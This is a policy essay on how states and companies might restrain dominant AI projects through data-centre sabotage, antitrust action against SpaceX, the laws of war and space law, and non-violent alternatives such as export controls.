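Officials can carry out these measures without killing anyone and can reverse most of them. They also have no reason to fear a nuclear response, while a foreign state that bombed Colossus 2 would have to consider one. A company under a nuclear state's protection is therefore exposed mainly to that state, at least at its domestic sites. Amazon's data centres in the Gulf had much less protection.

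Companies' dependence on governments for protection may grow. *AI Security Priorities* concludes that AI laboratories face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle. It recommends that governments share classified intelligence with the laboratories and develop ways to vet laboratory staff. A laboratory that accepted this help would be safer from foreign saboteurs, but its own government would probably learn more about its work.

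States also depend on companies. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after falling out with it, yet planned to keep using its model Claude in military systems for up to six months. The armed forces would find SpaceX harder to replace. Political Wire's *SpaceX Congressional Scrutiny Looms in Congress* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the government has no substitute for the company in critical military and space missions, and probably won't have one for years. The government could ground SpaceX's rockets, but it would then be unable to launch many of its own satellites.

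### The antitrust case against SpaceX

SpaceX builds rockets, operates the largest satellite fleet and, since its merger with xAI in 2026, owns an AI laboratory. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) estimates that SpaceX carried out 82 percent of the world's commercial launches in 2025 and owned about 65 percent of active satellites in low orbit by July 2026. Its main competitors in satellite internet, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already rely on it for launches (Tokos, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, 2026).

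*Don't let Elon Musk monopolize space compute*, an article in the American political newsletter Slow Boring, argues that SpaceX could turn its lead in rockets into a lead in AI by favouring its own laboratory. It calls for regulators to block the merger or, failing that, for Congress to make SpaceX a common carrier, which would have to publish its prices and offer every customer the same terms. Congress imposed similar rules on the railways in 1887.

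A modest price difference could keep competitors out of orbit. If launches cost SpaceX $100 per kilogram and it charged other AI companies $250, a competitor would pay roughly $2.5 billion more for each gigawatt, at about two tonnes per satellite. This would raise Forethought's median estimate for a gigawatt in orbit from $35.0 billion to $37.5 billion. A site on the public grid costs almost exactly the same, so only SpaceX would still save money by computing in orbit.

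In a filing to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) called such arguments anticompetitive. It said its limited use of radio frequencies left room for others and accused Amazon of demanding monopolies over certain orbits. Readers replying to Slow Boring also objected that no one had yet built an orbital data centre, so there was no market to protect.

The FCC has shown some interest in preserving competition. The Next Web's *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* reports that the agency excused Amazon from a July deadline to launch half its satellites, partly so that Americans would have several providers to choose from. But satellites that Amazon launches after the deadline temporarily lose their priority in using radio frequencies.

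### Why SpaceX's lead may not last

Slow Boring does not consider rocket launch a natural monopoly, and would relax the rules it proposes if three or four strong competitors appeared. But Forethought warns that SpaceX could use its three-to-five-year lead to secure the best orbits and build a supply chain, which might protect its position long after other companies had comparable rockets.

SpaceX's position in AI is much weaker than its position in launch. Its laboratory was using only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Forethought's slow scenario, even a monopoly on orbital computing would add only a few percent of the world's AI compute in 2031. In the fast scenario, orbit could hold about half of all compute by the end of 2030. SpaceX could then plausibly become dominant if it could buy enough chips to fill its satellites.

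American politics may also restrain Musk's businesses. Denning (2026), in *Is Musk Too Big to Foil?*, expects the Democratic majority that won Congress in November to investigate them. Investors' worries about this had already cut the combined value of SpaceX and Tesla, his car company, by $256 billion, enough to cover the cost of almost seven one-gigawatt sites on the grid for five years. Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, reports that a former Justice Department official thought a merger of the two companies faced real legal risks.

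None of this helps much if the government and the company want the same thing. Musk spent almost half a billion dollars on the Republicans' midterm campaign, though with little effect. Shortly before the election, Ukraine's use of SpaceX's satellite services was restricted, and Musk and the administration blamed each other. Whoever was responsible, Ukraine depended on a company that American officials could regulate but its own could not. If Washington backed a SpaceX bid for dominance, other countries would face American power as well as the company's.

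### What different challengers could threaten

Other countries have very different means of resisting such a bid, and some need no weapons.

| Challenger | What it could threaten | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| A superpower, such as China | Data centres, chip supply and satellites | Nuclear retaliation and the exposure of its own compute |
| A middle power, such as the Netherlands or the UAE | Sites and suppliers on its own territory | Economic pressure; owners can go elsewhere |
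| A nuclear state with little or no AI industry, such as North Korea | Missile strikes, and possibly satellites | Retaliation that might destroy its government |
| A non-state group | A substation, a cable or part of a site | Short interruptions, and police |

A middle power can have more influence over AI than its armed forces alone would give it. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that TSMC uses to print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could slow AI projects around the world by refusing export licences. A country that hosts a data centre could disconnect it, but usually only once, because the owner would build its next data centre elsewhere.

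A nuclear state with little AI of its own has less compute to lose in mutual sabotage. In that respect, a threat from North Korea is more believable than one from Russia, which has an AI industry to lose.

Non-state groups are poorly placed to restrain anyone. A large AI developer could have waited out a blackout like Berlin's. A group also has trouble offering a bargain, because if an owner cancelled its project to satisfy one group of saboteurs, that group could not promise that others would leave the owner's campuses alone.

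### Whether exposure mainly restrains the weak

The attacks of 2026 suggest that weaker owners and hosts feel the threat most. The attacks disrupted the UAE's plans and Yandex's business much more than Amazon's. A strong owner can absorb the loss of one campus and build the next one deeper inside a country that few others dare to attack. Exposure can therefore help a leader by restraining the countries and companies trying to catch up.

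Exposure may also give the most influence to whoever minds retaliation least. Suppose that stopping Astria's AI project is worth 40 points to both Belmar and Corvia. Belmar is a rich trading country, and Astria's retaliation would do it 60 points of harm. Corvia is an isolated dictatorship with little trade to lose, and its ruler has a deep bunker, so he puts the harm at 20. Only Corvia gains by attacking, even if Belmar has much better reasons to fear the project.

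Corvia's ruler could also use the threat to demand money or an end to sanctions. Giving in might encourage him to threaten again the following year.

But even if the country's ruler is indifferent to retaliation, Corvia's missiles might not get through Astria's defences. Astria could also threaten the ruler personally, raising the ruler's loss from an attack above 40 points. The worry is more serious in low orbit, where a single nuclear explosion could disable most satellites.

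### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

In a war, armed forces may deliberately attack only military objectives. A building counts as one if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security explains that a contract between a data centre's owner and a military is not enough. That military must be using that particular data centre, or be almost certain to use it. An attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

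Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting the enemy. No public evidence shows that any armed force was using the sites. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that at least one was very likely civilian and therefore an unlawful target. The law scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept (2026) that centres supporting the Pentagon's main cloud contract can be lawful targets.

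If an armed force uses part of a data centre, the whole building can become a military objective. The attacker must still ensure that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. American and Israeli lawyers exclude damage to civilian servers in the building from this comparison, while the International Committee of the Red Cross includes it. Both would count patients whose health suffered because a hospital lost its computing, but not people who only lost access to a banking app.

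Lawyers also disagree about whether backups count when judging the military advantage of an attack. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), holds that an attacker must judge the advantage without considering whether copies exist elsewhere. According to *Just Security*, copies reduce the advantage, which makes harm to civilians harder to justify. On that view, an owner that keeps copies of its data in several places gains some legal as well as physical protection.

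These rules are better suited to checking the use of AI than its development. Just Security adds that a data centre is not a lawful target merely because someone once trained a military model there. If Astria were using AI to direct an invasion, Belmar could lawfully strike the computers running it, subject to the limits on civilian harm. Belmar would have a much weaker case for bombing the data centre where the model was trained if that site had since returned to civilian work.

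MAIM would probably require a strike before any war had begun. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, so Belmar would have to argue that an unfinished model amounted to an imminent attack. Israel claimed self-defence after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. But Israel kept the military benefit, and a frightened government might decide that such a benefit outweighed condemnation.

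A data centre's owner would be unlikely to win compensation from the attacker. Tech Policy Press cites a 1923 tribunal ruling on telegraph cables that the United States had cut around Cuba during its war with Spain. The cables' British owner received nothing, partly because its contracts required it to carry Spanish government messages. Companies whose data centres serve armed forces are in a similar position.

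### Who answers for a private satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes every state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. The state that registers a satellite keeps legal control over it in orbit. SpaceX therefore can't escape American law by moving its chips into orbit, and anyone who attacked its satellites would be in a dispute with the United States. The treaty also bans states from placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

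The 1972 Liability Convention requires a country that launches an object into space to pay for any harm the object does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. The country must pay for damage in orbit only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. Only one case has led to a settlement under the convention. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

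A weather agency might lose a satellite to a fragment years after an attack in orbit. Its government would have to prove which satellite the fragment came from and who was at fault, but most small fragments are impossible to track. If the two governments failed to settle, a claims commission's decision would bind them only if both had agreed to be bound. The prospect of paying damages is unlikely to stop a state that is willing to shoot down satellites.

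The Lowy Institute wants governments to settle the wartime status of orbital data centres before companies deploy them, and to give purely civilian ones more protection than those that help choose battlefield targets. The distinction is reasonable but hard to check, because the same satellite could answer students' questions in the morning and analyse photographs of tanks in the afternoon without looking any different from outside.

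### The cost to bystanders

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's cloud networks run on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps. An attacker rarely knows which hospitals or payment systems depend on a particular building, so it cannot reliably estimate the harm in advance. UNIDIR adds that a country at war may keep its data in a neutral state. An enemy that bombed the data centre there would spread the war to people who had no part in it.

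A strike could even hurt companies that help prevent dominance. If a foreign state destroyed Colossus 2 to hold SpaceX back, it would also take compute from Anthropic, which uses the same campus and competes with SpaceX.

Governments can reduce this harm by keeping military computing separate from civilian computing. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected, according to Just Security. Amazon also offers the Pentagon portable data centres that operate separately from Amazon's civilian ones. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Beirut, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets, but that governments and companies must take precautions to keep them from becoming targets.

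An AI project that shares data centers with banks and hospitals may be safer from an enemy that wants to avoid harming civilians. Moving the project to a separate site would protect them but make the project easier to attack. MAIM's proponents would welcome this, since they want threats to be believable and civilian losses low, but most owners would probably prefer to keep the other customers.

Bystanders lose relatively little from a threat of sabotage that no one carries out, so the moral case for relying on such threats depends largely on how often they fail. Most of the people who would be harmed by a failure have no say in whether the threat is made.

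### Whether limits can work without sabotage

Inspection, shared control and legal limits could restrain an owner without cutting off its customers. Common-carrier rules would require SpaceX to give competitors equal access to orbit while still letting it profit from its rockets. Tokos wants American agencies to form a joint task force on space communications and work with other countries on common rules. Inspectors could check large projects of every kind, much as MAIM's proponents suggest.

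Satellite communications are an example of shared control. In 1964 the United States and other countries founded Intelsat, a consortium that owned and ran communications satellites. Phenomenal World argues that it also served American interests, since an American company managed it and the United States was its largest investor. The Soviet Union set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik. In 2000 Congress passed a law that pushed Intelsat into private ownership. Shared control gave other countries access to the technology but not equal power, and it ended once the United States wanted something else.

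Supporters of deterrence can reply that every limit needs some threat behind it. SpaceX would obey a common-carrier law because courts could fine it and the FAA could ground its rockets. No court has comparable power over the United States or China. Inspectors could dismantle Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1990s because Iraq had just lost a war.

States can also make threats that don't involve physical attack. In October 2025 China announced wider controls on exports of rare earths, metals that high-technology industries need. Within weeks it suspended the controls in a deal that also paused some American export restrictions. States could similarly back an AI agreement by threatening to withhold chips or minerals, or to restart their own paused projects. Carrying out these threats would cost bystanders money but would not put hospitals offline overnight.

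Economic pressure works slowly and, like an attack on chip factories, does little to stop a project that is nearly finished. A state close to its goal might accept a trade embargo if it expected to dominate the countries imposing it. If governments had agreed on nothing by the project's last few months, sabotage might be one of the few ways left to stop it in time.
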